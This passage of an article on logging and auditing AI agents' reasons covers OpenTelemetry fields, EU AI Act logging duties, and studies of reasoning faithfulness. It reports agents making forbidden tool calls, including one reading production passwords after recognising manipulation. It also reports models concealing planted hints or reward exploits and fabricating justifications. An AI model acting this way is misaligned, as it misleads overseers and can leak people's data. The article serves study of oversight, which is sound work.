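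With the default settings, the engineer investigating the kettle would see that the agent called its order-lookup tool at step 2 and that the call finished without an error, but she wouldn't see the number 1182 or the delivery date. The log would be accurate but useless for finding this mistake. If the shop stored the content separately, she could follow the log's reference to it, unless someone had deleted it before the customer complained.

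OpenTelemetry's conventions define fields for tool calls, but none for why the agent made the call. The "finish reasons" field records why the model stopped writing, for example to call a tool. Another field records how many tokens the model used for reasoning, but not their content. The conventions also define an event for evaluation results. It can include an explanation, but the evaluator writes it, usually to justify a score for the agent's answer. Wang notes that the conventions don't expose a model's private reasoning.

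A developer can get around this fairly easily by making the reason a required argument of the decide_refund tool. If argument logging is switched on, the log will then include the reason. But other companies' software won't identify this argument as a self-report unless the developer tells those companies that it is one.

The conventions also keep changing. According to Greptime, every release from version 1.37 to 1.41 changed the part on generative AI. Version 1.37 renamed the field for the model's provider, so searching older logs for the new name would find nothing. In June 2026 the project moved these conventions to their own repository. Wang reports that on August 21 they still had "Development" status there and no official release. An organization that wants to read its logs in two years should store the version of the conventions with each log.

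Many agents reach tools on someone else's server through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for connecting models to tools. If the agent's program and the server keep separate, unlinked traces, an engineer can see a request go out but can't match it to what the server did. Version 1.39 of the conventions introduced standard fields for MCP calls. When both sides also pass a shared trace identifier, the server's span appears inside the agent's.

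The library has a place for reasons but no evidence to check them against. The conventions can hold most of that evidence but have no standard place for reasons, so neither provides the full kettle record. *Transparency in Agentic AI* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, concludes that too little research addresses what to record during an agent's life and how to verify it. It proposes a standard bundle of evidence called the Minimal Explanation Packet.

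### Logging under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's logging duties apply to high-risk systems, which include those that score credit applications, filter job applicants or decide who gets public benefits. A shop's refund agent isn't in any of these categories, so the duties wouldn't normally apply to it.

Article 12 requires a high-risk system to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its lifetime. Help Net Security explains that the logs must help identify situations in which the system may present a risk or undergo a substantial modification, support the provider's monitoring after sale, and let the deployer monitor the system in operation. Under Article 13, the provider must document how deployers can collect and interpret the logs. Article 19 requires providers, and Article 26 requires deployers, to keep the logs they control for at least six months. Financial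 firms can keep them with their existing regulatory records.

The Act prescribes no format or list of fields for most systems' logs. For remote biometric identification, such as recognizing faces in a crowd, Article 12(3) requires logs to include the period of each use, the database searched, the input that led to a match and the people who verified the result. These logs also do not have to include the reason for the match.

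The Act doesn't explicitly require tamper-proof storage either. According to a Help Net Security article, a log has no value as evidence if someone could have altered it without leaving a trace. The article's author is building a signing tool called Asqav. The claim seems too strong, since investigators routinely use ordinary business records and weigh them against other evidence. Signatures would matter most when the company that keeps the log is also under suspicion.

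The Digital Omnibus postponed these duties along with the other high-risk rules. They now apply from December 2, 2027 for Annex III uses such as credit scoring, and from August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026).

Technical standards could eventually supply the missing detail. A European draft, prEN 18229-1, covers logging and human oversight, and an international draft, ISO/IEC DIS 24970, covers AI system logging. Neither was finished when Help Net Security described them in spring 2026, during the Omnibus negotiations. A company that builds an agent before the standards are finished has to choose its own log fields and might have to change them later.

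None of these four articles requires a log to record why the system acted. The duties to give reasons come from other rules, such as Regulation B and Article 86. Those rules concern decisions about a person and wouldn't require a reason for an intermediate action, such as the order lookup in the kettle case. A company could also comply with Article 86 by writing its explanation only after someone asked for one. It would then have to reconstruct the system's reasons from the log, and if the log recorded only events, much of the explanation would be guesswork.

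### Tokens, delay and missing reasons

Reasons take time and money to produce. If the four fields take 150 tokens and the model writes 50 tokens a second, each action takes three seconds longer. A run of 27 steps, the median length of the failed coding runs that Zhao and colleagues studied, would use 4,050 extra tokens and take 81 seconds longer.

Rereading the records can cost more than writing them. At each step, the model normally reads everything that came before, so it rereads the first record 26 times, the second 25 times, and so on. That adds up to 351 readings, or 52,650 tokens. At assumed prices of $15 per million tokens written and $3 per million read, writing the records costs 6 cents and rereading them costs 16. Many providers charge less for text that the model has recently read, and the harness can also remove old reasons from the context after storing them. These costs hardly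 matter for a $60 refund, but they would for an agent that takes millions of small actions.

Missing reasons are harder to deal with. *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together* (Magistrali and Shani, 2026) describes an experiment with groups of simulated security analysts, all using the small model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Each agent had to escalate or dismiss an alert and give a one-sentence reason. In 92,874 decisions where the agents could see each other's reasons, 27.2% of the reasons contradicted the action. The researchers' software discarded these reasons and replaced some of them, which gave 11.0% of all decisions a new reason and left 16.2% with none.

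The software drew each action at random, using the probabilities that the model gave to the two actions, separately from the text that the model wrote. If the model gave 55% to escalation and 45% to dismissal, it might write a case for escalating while the software drew a dismissal. These figures therefore don't show that models contradict themselves a quarter of the time. An ordinary agent writes its reason and its action in one piece of text, so this cause of mismatch wouldn't arise. The rate also varied a lot with the setup, and was only 3.3% in the 51,482 decisions where agents couldn't see each other's reasons.

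The same problem could appear in any agent whose harness can override the model. If the shop's code refuses a proposed refund because the customer has reached a spending limit, the model's reason will be one for granting the refund. The harness should keep that reason with the original proposal and record its own reason for the override. Asking the model to explain the refusal would fill the field with a justification for a decision the model didn't make. Magistrali and Shani say that their regenerated reasons are justifications after the fact. A harness that asks again should mark the new reason as regenerated, because otherwise a log with no empty fields could look better than it is.

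### Asking before or after the decision

Asking an agent for a reason can also change its decision. In *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?*, Cai, Hu and colleagues (2026) had language models answer a survey about affordable housing as if they were Americans with a given political party and housing situation. The questions were whether they would support a project two miles from home and another an eighth of a mile away, and how they would vote on each.

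In one experiment, the researchers used three models of 12 to 14 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They gave each model 90 sets of questions in three formats: choices only, a choice followed by a brief explanation, and an explanation followed by a choice. Each set had four main questions, so the researchers could compare each model's 360 choices in each explanation format with its choices on the same questions without an explanation. The table shows how many differed.

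| Model | Explanation first | Choice first | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 20.6% | 3.6% | 17.0 |
| Phi-4 14B | 29.7% | 20.6% | 9.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 35.3% | 1.4% | 33.9 |

The choice-first column helps to show how much of this is noise, because a model that has already written its choice can't revise it in the explanation that follows. Most of the differences in that column therefore probably come from random variation between runs and the change in instructions. These two factors account for very little of the effect for Gemma and Qwen. For Phi-4 they could account for about two-thirds, so the 29.7% figure overstates the explanation's effect.

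Averages can hide these changes. Explaining first lowered Gemma's mean score by 0.356 on a four-point scale, but Phi-4's mean moved by only 0.011 because about as many of its choices became more supportive as became less supportive. A shop that compared only its overall refund rate before and after adding a reason field might see no change, even if different customers were getting refunds. The content of the explanations also changed when they came first, with mentions of distance rising by 34 percentage points for Phi-4, 32 for Qwen and 14 for Gemma.

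Cai and colleagues didn't test which format gave better answers, and the models simulated survey respondents rather than calling tools. Asking for a reason may also affect many newer models less, because they already reason at length before answering. Still, the experiment is a good argument for treating an agent as a different agent once a reason field is added, and for testing it again.

A reason written before a decision can be one of its causes, since it is part of the model's input when the model chooses. It may still not be faithful, because other parts of the input can determine the choice. A reason written afterwards cannot affect the decision, and the model writes it to justify a choice that is already in its input. This later reason can still affect subsequent steps if it stays in the context.

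In a tool call, whether the model writes its reason before or after its decision depends on how the tools are defined, which a developer might overlook. Models usually write a tool's name before its arguments. If the shop has separate tools called issue_refund and refuse_refund, the model picks one before it writes the required reason, even if the reason is the first argument. With a single tool called decide_refund, the developer can put the reason before or after the verdict and use constrained output to enforce that order. Either way, the harness receives the whole call before it runs anything, so it can check the evidence before it issues a refund.

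Putting the verdict first therefore seems safer for a shop that already has a well-tested agent and wants records for diagnosis. The shop should still run a set of past cases with and without the reason field and compare the verdicts case by case. As with an erasure test, it needs to run each version several times to separate the field's effect from random variation.

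## A poker agent that states its inputs, rule and decision

Software can check whether an agent's stated reason justifies its action if the record has separate fields for the numbers, the rule and the decision. This is harder when the reason is free text. In *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason*, Yufeng Wang (2026) tested such a record with language models playing Texas Hold'em against each other. In one version of the experiment, the models wrote four labeled lines before every move: EQUITY, POT_ODDS, RULE and DECISION. Poker suits this test because a computer can estimate how strong a hand is, and each move can be compared with that estimate.

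### Equity, pot odds and the reference rule

A poker player facing a bet can fold (give up the hand), call (match the bet) or raise (bet more). If there is no bet to match, she can check, which means staying in for free. Her equity is the share of the pot she would win on average if nobody folded. Ignoring ties, this is her chance of winning. The pot odds measure the price of staying in:

pot odds = amount to call / (pot + amount to call)

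Suppose the pot holds 50 chips and calling costs 10. The pot odds are 10/60, or 0.167. A player with equity e wins 50 chips with probability e and otherwise loses 10, so a call earns her 50e − 10(1 − e) = 60e − 10 chips on average. This is zero when e is 10/60, so the pot odds are the equity at which a call breaks even, if there is no more betting.

Wang's simulator estimated each hand's true equity from 500 random simulations and then applied a fixed reference rule. The player should fold if her equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, and call if it is in between. Wang doesn't claim this rule is optimal, since computing optimal play with several players is intractable.

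The rule is very aggressive. When a player can check for free, the pot odds are zero, so the rule requires her to raise with any equity above 0.05, which nearly every hand has.

### Two checks on one decision

Wang reproduces this record from the logs of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic:

| Line | Entry |
|---|---|
| EQUITY | 0.42 |
| POT_ODDS | 0.167 |
| RULE | Fold if equity is below the pot odds, raise if it is more than 0.05 above them, otherwise call |
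| DECISION | Call |

The first check is whether the agent did what it stated. It wrote "call" and it called, so the record passes.

The second check is whether the stated decision follows from the stated numbers and rule. The record fails this check because the threshold for raising is 0.167 + 0.05 = 0.217, and 0.42 is well above it, so the agent should have raised. The agent said correctly that a call was profitable (with the pot above, it would earn 15.2 chips on average). But it also said that "raising is not justified given the hand's marginal strength against multiple opponents", and the rule includes neither marginal strength nor the number of opponents.

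Wang describes this as an agent contradicting its own rule, but the prompt dictated the RULE line word for word, so the agent may have copied a rule it didn't use. Either way, an engineer can tell from the failed check that something other than the stated rule affected the decision.

### Tagged and free-text conclusions

For the first check, software has to extract the agent's stated decision. When Wang's software read the DECISION line, Haiku's stated decision differed from its action 0.7% of the time. Wang also tried a simpler parser that looked for phrases such as "should raise" or "best to call" in free text and took the last one. It reported a mismatch of 26.4% and found a decision in just 51% of the responses. For Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the mismatch was 1.8% with the DECISION line and 22.0% with the phrase parser.

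Most of the larger mismatch figures came from the parser misreading the model's text. Suppose a model writes, "It is best to call. Against a single opponent I should raise." The parser extracts "raise" and reports a mismatch when the model calls. A researcher relying on this parser could conclude that models act against their own reasoning a quarter of the time.

The agent writes the DECISION line just before the action, so it only has to repeat a word to make the two match. The 0.7% mismatch rate therefore shows that an auditor can rely on the line to match the move, but not that the reasoning above it produced the move.

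### Assigning errors to a stage

Haiku made 2,032 decisions in the four-line format, and 1,928 of the records were readable. It chose the reference move in 62.1% of these and a different move in the other 731. For 653 of these errors, the software could read all four lines and sort the error by cause. Wang repeated the experiment with DeepSeek-Reasoner, a model trained to reason at length before answering.

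| Cause of error | Claude Haiku 4.5 (653 errors) | DeepSeek-Reasoner (466 errors) |
|---|---|---|
| Stated equity more than 0.15 from the simulator's | 37.8% | 51.5% |
| Reasonable inputs, but the stated rule misapplied | 33.4% | 8.4% |
| Borderline, with equity near a threshold | 28.8% | 40.1% |

This breakdown is the main benefit of the format. A developer who knows only that adherence is 62.1% can see that the agent often departs from the rule, but not what to repair. If the equity estimates are wrong, she can give the agent a calculator. If the estimates are fine but the agent misapplies the rule, she can have ordinary code compare the two numbers. The second repair would address a third of Haiku's errors but only a twelfth of DeepSeek's.

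DeepSeek's figures are less certain because only 62% of its responses contained a readable record. It sometimes stopped before writing the labeled lines, a problem that the schema enforcement described earlier would reduce. Among readable records, it misapplied the rule in 3.1% of decisions, compared with 11.3% for Haiku. Its overall rate would match Haiku's only if it misapplied the rule in about a quarter of the responses without a readable record, which seems unlikely.

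To reduce misapplication of the rule, Wang also gave two of the four Haiku agents at a table an extra instruction to apply it mechanically, without caveats about the quality of the hand. Misapplication fell from 13.9% of decisions to 6.8%, and agreement with the reference move rose from 60.6% to 68.8%. In a separate run, including a similar rule in the prompt without asking for written lines had made little difference. Haiku chose the reference move 54.6% of the time with that prompt and 53.1% with no guidance.

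In 99.5% of Haiku's 218 misapplications in the original run, the rule required a raise and Haiku called, checked or folded instead. Wang attributes this caution to a habit of hedging, and the success of the mechanical instruction supports that explanation. But a competent player would also depart from such an aggressive rule mostly by raising less. The instruction made Haiku follow the rule more closely, but the experiment doesn't show that it made Haiku better at poker.

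Only the rule check works from the record alone. To find bad inputs, Wang needed the simulator's estimate of the true equity. Without such an outside source, a record with a wrong input can pass both checks, as the kettle refusal would.

### Auditing longer reasoning

Poker needs one comparison per move, but many tasks need a dozen steps. In *Semi-structured LLM Reasoners Can Be Rigorously Audited*, Leng, Cohen and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write its reasoning in a format that resembles Python code. Each step has a name from a fixed list, along with its inputs and outputs. The steps are not executable, but software can search them.

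One task was to read a patient's notes and calculate a medical score from a list of rules. An audit can compare the number of rules the model listed with the number it then evaluated. If it listed five and evaluated four, it skipped one. The two counts differed in 14.0% of cases. The model's final answer was right in 21% of those cases, compared with 47% of the cases where the counts matched. A mismatch was therefore a useful warning, although most of the answers that passed the audit were still wrong.

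Some of the flaws that audits found didn't make the answers less accurate. On a related task that used formulas, 49.0% of the traces failed an exact check of the arithmetic, but their answers were about as accurate (84%) as those from traces that passed (83%). The benchmark accepted answers within a tolerance, so a trace could fail the audit because of a small rounding error and still give a correct answer.

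Leng and colleagues wrote these audits by hand for each task. They also tried an automatic alternative, a statistical model that flags unusual sequences of step names. On the formula task, the most typical third of traces gave the right answer 97% of the time, and the least typical third did so 72% of the time. The method was less reliable elsewhere. When Claude Sonnet 3.5 did the rule-based task, its typical traces gave the right answer less often than its unusual ones (32% against 46%), though the difference could be due to chance.

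An agent can also audit its reasoning before it acts. *Verify Before You Commit* (Yuan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes SAVER, a system that writes four candidate lines of reasoning and picks two that differ in structure. It looks for steps that the evidence doesn't support, rewrites only those steps, and repeats the audit up to ten times. In one example, the agent guessed that an arena seated 3,700 people, based on the size of similar arenas. The audit flagged the guess, and the agent replaced it with a figure from a retrieved source.

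Yuan and colleagues tested SAVER with Llama-3.1-8B on questions that require combining facts from several documents. With SAVER, 81.4% of reasoning traces had no detected fault, compared with 24.9% for an ordinary chain of thought. Exact-answer accuracy rose much less, from 38.3% to 43.7%. The repairs probably didn't cause this gain, because SAVER without the repair step scored 44.0%, although only 33.7% of its traces had no detected fault.

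SAVER also repaired its reasoning under the same auditing protocol that later scored it, so a high score is unsurprising. The repaired traces may well be easier to check, and an agent that stores its beliefs for later steps could benefit from storing fewer unsupported ones. But if a developer adds an audit and the agent's reasons look cleaner, its decisions may not have improved.

### Reasons composed to fit a choice

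A record can also pass every audit if the agent made its choice first and then wrote numbers and a rule to fit. *Therefore I am. I Think* (Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues, 2026) looked for choices that two small reasoning models had made before they wrote any reasoning. The researchers trained a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, to predict whether the models would call a tool. Before the first word of reasoning, the probe scored above 0.90 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

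Prediction alone doesn't prove much, since some requests obviously need a tool and a probe could detect that. The researchers therefore altered the activations to push the models toward or away from a tool call. At the strongest setting, this reversed between 11% and 79% of the choices, depending on the model, benchmark and direction.

In one case, a user asked for the song "Baby Shark", and the only available tool set the volume. The unaltered model replied that it couldn't play music. The altered model treated the volume tool as the way to play the song, concluded that it should set the volume to 100, and called the tool. Its stated reason matched its action but didn't mention that the researchers had pushed it toward calling a tool. This was typical for that model, Qwen3-4B. On one benchmark, two AI judges agreed on the classification of 58 cases in which the push had produced a tool call.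 In 53 of them, the model had invented facts, default values or user intentions to support the call.

The alteration stayed on while the models reasoned, so it may have worked partly through the reasoning. Other experiments found that written reasoning can strongly affect the action. *Why2Speak* (2026) probed a model that could act or abstain. Until the last quarter of the model's reasoning, the probes did not predict its choice much better than the text alone did. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (2026) transplanted reasoning from one decision into another, and the agents' actions followed the transplanted text.

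*Computation, Not Memory* (2026) tested a case in which an agent had to work out a file's current state. The agent read a log in which the file started out locked or unlocked and then switched once. Without written reasoning, Qwen3-8B moved the file in 17 cases where it was now locked and 4 where it was now unlocked, apparently because it followed the file's original state. With its own reasoning, it moved the file in 4 locked cases and 37 unlocked ones. Reasoning seems to matter more in some experiments than in others, possibly because it is often obvious whether a request needs a tool, while a file's current state may take some working out.

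Wang's checks compare the lines of a record but never change them, so they can't distinguish a reason that produced the decision from one written to fit it. An engineer could test this by changing EQUITY from 0.42 to 0.10 and letting the agent continue. If it still called, the number probably had little influence. This test would miss a cause that appears in none of the four lines, such as the hints that researchers plant in other experiments.

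### Refusals alongside tool calls

An agent's statements and actions can differ far more often when a fixed format doesn't put them side by side. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) gave six models harmful requests and tools that could carry them out, such as one for querying patient records. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, neither of which is current. Even when the instructions stressed safety, models attempted a forbidden tool call and then refused in their final message in 219 runs. When the instructions encouraged tool use, GPT-5.2 refused in 266 final messages but had attempted a forbidden call in 211 of those runs (79.3%). The rate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 was 7.2%.

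The final message came after all the tool calls, so some of these refusals may not be contradictions. A model could fetch the patient records, recognize what they were, and refuse to pass them on. Its refusal would be accurate about disclosure, even though it had already made the forbidden query. In Wang's experiment, by contrast, the tag came before the action and concerned the same choice.

Models also noted a risk in their reasoning and then went ahead. In one run, Claude recognized an attempt to manipulate it and wrote that it shouldn't help bypass security. It then decided to "let the access controls handle whether the user has permission" and tried to read four production passwords and keys. The full text explains its attempt to read them quite well. A record with only a "risk identified" field would have misled readers, who would expect the agent to have stopped.

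Asking a model in advance what it would do is also unreliable. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) gave five models matched versions of the same harmful requests, with and without tools. Between 10% and 52% of the requests that a model refused in ordinary chat led to an unsafe tool call when tools were available. The versions with tools also named the tools to use, so the wording may account for part of the difference.

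In *Says Block, Still Acts*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026) investigated why a model can judge that an action should be blocked and still prefer to take it. They altered the internal activations of three models to push their safety judgments toward BLOCK. At the standard strength, this moved the models' preferences between actions only 1.0% to 3.6% as much as an alteration aimed directly at the action. In another test, the models wrote a judgment and then chose an action. Changing the internal state behind the judgment had almost no effect when the written word stayed the same. But in one model, Mistral, changing the written word between ALLOW and BLOCK strongly shifted the preferred action.

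Writing a verdict first may therefore help control the action, at least in some models. *From Knowing to Acting* (2026) found something similar with harmless tasks that all required a tool. One Qwen model often judged correctly that it needed a tool but failed to call it. This was 42.6 percentage points more common than the reverse, where the model judged that it didn't need a tool but called one. The gap was only 2.0 points in a version of the model that reasoned first.

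A harness can catch the remaining mismatches if the verdict is in a field that comes before the call. In the shop, it would compare the DECISION field with the requested action and stop a refund labeled "refuse". Cartagena and Teixeira's results suggest that this check has to block the call, not just discourage it. When they used software to block forbidden calls, the models still attempted them about as often, but under neutral instructions, leaks of personal data into their replies fell by 6 to 31 percentage points.

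## Experiments with planted hints

Wang's checks can't reveal a cause that the agent left out of its record. To catch an omission, a researcher has to know one of the causes in advance, and the easiest way to know one is to plant it. She asks a model a multiple-choice question, then asks it again with a hint added, such as a remark that a professor favors option C. If the answer changes to C, the hint probably caused the change, and she reads the model's stated reasons to see whether they mention the hint.

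Suppose she asks 100 questions and the hint switches 40 answers to the option it favors. Ten of those 40 explanations admit that the hint played a part. The disclosure rate is

10 / 40 = 25%

The other 60 questions don't count, because the hint didn't change their answers.

Some switches happen by chance, since a model can answer the same question differently on a second try. If 2 of the 40 answers would have switched to C anyway, the rate among switches caused by the hint is 10/38, or 26%, so the correction hardly matters. It matters more when hints rarely change a model's answers. If only 4 answers switch, 2 of them by chance, and one explanation mentions the hint, the measured rate is 25%, but the rate among switches caused by the hint is 50%.

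An engineer could test the refund agent in the same way, by adding the note about three returned items to 100 test accounts and counting how many of the new refusals mention it.

### From Turpin to reasoning models

Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, traces the design to Turpin and colleagues' *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). Turpin and colleagues planted cues such as a pattern in the position of the correct answers or an answer suggested by an expert. The models followed the cues, but their chains of thought contained other reasons for the answers. Also in 2023, Lanham and colleagues at Anthropic altered the chain of thought itself by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it. They found that the effect on the answer varied a lot from task to task.

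In 2025, Chen, Benton and colleagues at Anthropic applied the hint test to reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, using six types of hint on exam questions. According to Young, when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet disclosed it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. The explanations that left out the hint were longer than those that mentioned it, so the models didn't omit it just to be brief. Models that learned to exploit hints for reward in further training mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

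### Disclosure rates in 2026

Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, including several from late 2025 and early 2026. Each model answered 498 questions with and without six hints, all of which favored a wrong answer. Five of the hints were sentences or tags in the prompt, and they changed 10,276 answers. Claude Sonnet 4 then judged whether each chain of thought relied on the hint. By its judgments, the models disclosed 69.7% of the hints, from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The disclosure rate had little to do with model size.

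Young's second method was to search the text for telltale phrases and ask a panel of three models about the remaining cases. The table compares the results.

| Hint | Switched answers | Disclosed, according to Claude | Disclosed, according to phrase search and panel |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model chose this answer in an earlier conversation | 650 | 35.5% | 68.6% |
| A Stanford professor believes this answer | 2,034 | 53.9% | 97.3% |
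| The question's metadata contains this answer | 1,531 | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automated grader expects this answer | 2,829 | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| Someone took this answer from the key without permission | 3,232 | 79.4% | 88.4% |

The professor hint has the second-lowest rate by one method and the highest by the other. A phrase search counts any mention of the professor, even in a sentence that dismisses his opinion, while Claude had to decide whether the reasoning depended on that opinion. Either standard is defensible. An engineer could learn from a bare mention that the hint came up in the reasoning, but not that it decided the answer.

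DeepSeek-R1's disclosure rate was 74.8% in Young's experiment, nearly twice the 39% measured a year earlier. Young suggests several possible explanations for the difference. His hints were more explicit, his judge accepted more kinds of acknowledgment, and the model may have changed between the experiments. The higher rates in 2026 therefore don't show that models have become better at disclosing hints.

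There is less evidence about the leading commercial models. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, argue that planted hints rarely change capable models' answers, which leaves too few switched answers to study. They quote Anthropic's documentation for Claude Sonnet 4.5, in which the company said it did "not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". In Young's experiment, however, hints still switched between 20% and 45% of answers on average, depending on the model.

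Whether a hint is helpful or harmful also seems to affect how often a model acknowledges it. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 solved 445 logic puzzles and acknowledged 94.6% of the harmful hints but less than 2% of the helpful ones. If that pattern is general, records are least likely to include an influence when it led to a good answer, and engineers seldom investigate good answers.

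Young also searched for acknowledgments of the hint in both the chain of thought and the final answer. They appeared in about 87.5% of the chains of thought but only 28.6% of the answers. For OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93.0% and 0%. He concludes that models suppress the acknowledgment. But the prompt asked them only to select an answer, so a model that replied "C" wasn't necessarily concealing anything. A better test for decision records would require a reason in the final answer. Still, a company that stores the reason field and deletes the chain of thought could delete the only mention of a decision's real cause.

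### Incomplete and unfaithful explanations

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that the hint test misclassifies incomplete explanations as unfaithful. Many factors influence a model at once, and a few paragraphs of text have to leave most of them out. An explanation could omit the hint and still describe reasoning that led to the answer.

They tested this on three small models, which failed to mention the hint in at least 80% of switched answers. First they used Lanham and colleagues' method of replacing the entire chain of thought with three dots. If the answer changed, the text had contributed to the original answer. The answer changed in more than 20% of the supposedly unfaithful cases in many of their setups, and in 60% in one.

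Next they sampled 128 answers to each question and estimated the chance that at least one out of k answers would mention the hint. For Gemma 3 4B and the professor hint, the chance was close to 90% at k = 16. Zaman and Srivastava take this as a sign that the hint was part of the model's reasoning but often didn't fit into a single explanation. The figure is less impressive than it looks. If each answer mentions the hint with probability p, independently of the others, the chance is

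1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

which is already 89% when p is 13%. An agent normally leaves one record per decision, so an engineer would get the 13%. They also point out that the chance barely rose with k for two other hints, which suggests omissions of a different kind. But a very low p would produce that too. At 0.5%, for example, the chance after 16 answers is only 8%.

Their best evidence comes from testing different combinations of input and reasoning. Let p(input, reasoning) be the probability that the model gives the hinted answer for a given combination. The model wrote the "old" reasoning without the hint and the "new" reasoning with it.

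direct effect = p(hint, old) − p(no hint, old)

indirect effect = p(no hint, new) − p(no hint, old)

Suppose the model gives the hinted answer 10% of the time with no hint and the old reasoning. Adding the hint while keeping the old reasoning raises this to 30%, so the direct effect is 20 points. Removing the hint but inserting the new reasoning gives 35%, so the indirect effect is 25 points. In the real experiment, the professor hint had a significant indirect effect in all three models, which means it changed the answer by changing the reasoning, although the new reasoning supposedly never mentioned the professor.

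The word "supposedly" is necessary because the software that looked for mentions of the hint found only 31% of them. Zaman and Srivastava therefore repeated some of their other tests, including the test with three dots, on texts that contained none of the hint's words, and reached the same conclusions.

They are probably right that a chain of thought can help produce a decision without naming everything that influenced it. For diagnosis, however, an omission is a problem whatever its cause. Suppose the note on the customer's account makes the refund agent read the policy strictly, and the agent then reasons that 45 days is over the limit and no exception applies. That reasoning did produce the refusal, but an engineer reading it would investigate the policy instead of the note.

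### Altering one step of the reasoning

In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) tests whether changing a single step of an agent's reasoning changes its final answer. An agent built on GPT-4o first answers a question step by step. The software then rewrites the first step to contradict the original, and the agent continues from there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet rates the similarity S of the two final answers from 0 to 1, and the faithfulness score is 1 − S. If the answers are nearly identical, Khanzadeh counts a violation, arguing that the stated reasoning can't have produced the answer.

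He reports violation rates of 92% for general knowledge, 96% for science and 20% for mathematics. In one case, the altered first step denied that humans cause global warming, but the agent's final answer was almost the same as before, with a similarity of 0.97.

This may measure error correction more than faithfulness, because the agent rewrites all the later steps. Khanzadeh notes that the agent often spots the contradiction and returns to its original view. If it writes "the first step is wrong" and then gives the right answer, its reasoning and answer agree, but the test still counts a violation. Similarly, if someone changed "45 days" to "12 days" in a refund agent's reasoning, the agent might reread the order lookup, correct the number and refuse the refund. To tell whether an agent corrected the change or ignored it, a tester would have to read the later steps or prevent the agent from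 rewriting them.

The numbers are also hard to reconcile. Khanzadeh describes a set of 500 questions but gives an overall violation rate of 77% for 30 audits. The rates by subject can't come from those 30, because a rate that rounds to 96% requires at least 23 audits and one that rounds to 92% requires at least 12. Those two subjects alone would need at least 35 audits, without counting any in mathematics.

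The low rate for mathematics fits a common argument in defense of chains of thought. A model can recall a capital city without writing anything first, but to do a long calculation it has to write down and use intermediate results, which anyone reading the text can see. A model can use a hint that gives away the answer without writing down any such steps, so the hint is unusually easy to leave out. On this view, planted hints are close to a worst case, and a complicated plan would be harder to hide than a simple influence. The experiment with the locked file, in which Qwen3-8B tracked the file's state much better with written reasoning, also supports the argument.

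Young summarizes a related argument by Baker and colleagues that a chain of thought can help detect misbehavior even if it isn't fully faithful. Researchers call this property monitorability. It depends on whether a reader can detect a particular behavior from the text, which doesn't require the text to describe every cause.

The argument has limits. Young cites work by Roger and Greenblatt showing that models can encode reasoning in text in ways a human reader can't interpret. Many of an agent's decisions are also too easy to need written reasoning. Choosing which of two orders to look up takes no calculation, so the refund agent could choose the wrong one without writing anything informative about why.

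### Irrelevant wording and labels

A self-report can also change even when the task stays the same. Szeider (2026), in *LLM Self-Explanations Fail Semantic Invariance*, asked four models to submit data to a system that rejected every attempt with a new demand, so they couldn't complete the task. With each tool call, the models also had to rate their own strain from 1 (at ease) to 7 (maximum distress). In half of the 80 main runs, they had a tool that supposedly cleared "processing strain" but did nothing for the task. In the other half, they had a neutral tool for checking the system's status. The table shows the average change in rating after a model used each tool.

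| Model | After the relief tool | After the status check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | −0.38 | −0.08 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −1.48 | 0.00 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | −1.52 | −0.30 |
| Grok 4 | −1.38 | −0.57 |

The tool's description accounted for most of the effect. When Szeider kept the description but made the tool's reply more neutral, ratings fell by 1.29 points on average, about as much as with the original reply (1.17). In another version, he told the models to base their ratings only on whether their submissions succeeded. Gemini's and Grok's ratings still fell, while Claude stopped using the tool.

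Part of the fall could be a selection effect. The relief tool's description included an instruction to use it when noticing strain, so models may have used it when their ratings were unusually high and likely to fall anyway. The status check's description had no such instruction, so the status check isn't a perfect control. But Claude's average rating over whole sessions was also lower with the relief tool (3.01) than with the status check (3.65), which selection can't easily explain.

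The larger problem is that Szeider measured reports of a state, not reasons for a decision. He also acknowledges that the description may have changed something inside the model, much as a placebo can reduce a patient's pain, in which case the lower rating would be accurate. His results are weak evidence about stated reasons, but they give good reason not to trust the confidence field in a decision record. He suggests testing such a field by giving the agent a meaningless message, such as "calibration complete", and checking whether the confidence it reports rises.

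In *Faithful or Fabricated?*, Tapwal, Kumar and Maple (2026) ran a similar test on models that judge other models' work. Five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters compared pairs of summaries and explained their verdicts. In most experiments, the two summaries were paraphrases with the same content. The researchers labeled one as written by a language model and the other as written by older software. They also hid the labels, swapped them, replaced them with meaningless badges, and showed the swapped labels before revealing the true ones. The texts stayed the same, so a judge that looked only at the evidence should have given the same verdict and reasons each time.

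When Tapwal and colleagues revealed the true labels, judges with an ordinary prompt changed 76% to 85% of their verdicts. The researchers see this as strong evidence that the labels drove the verdicts, but they never asked judges to reconsider with the labels unchanged. With two equally good summaries, a second request alone might change a judge's verdict. Also, when the judges saw only swapped labels, their verdicts barely moved toward the summary that the labels favored, which is odd if they were following labels.

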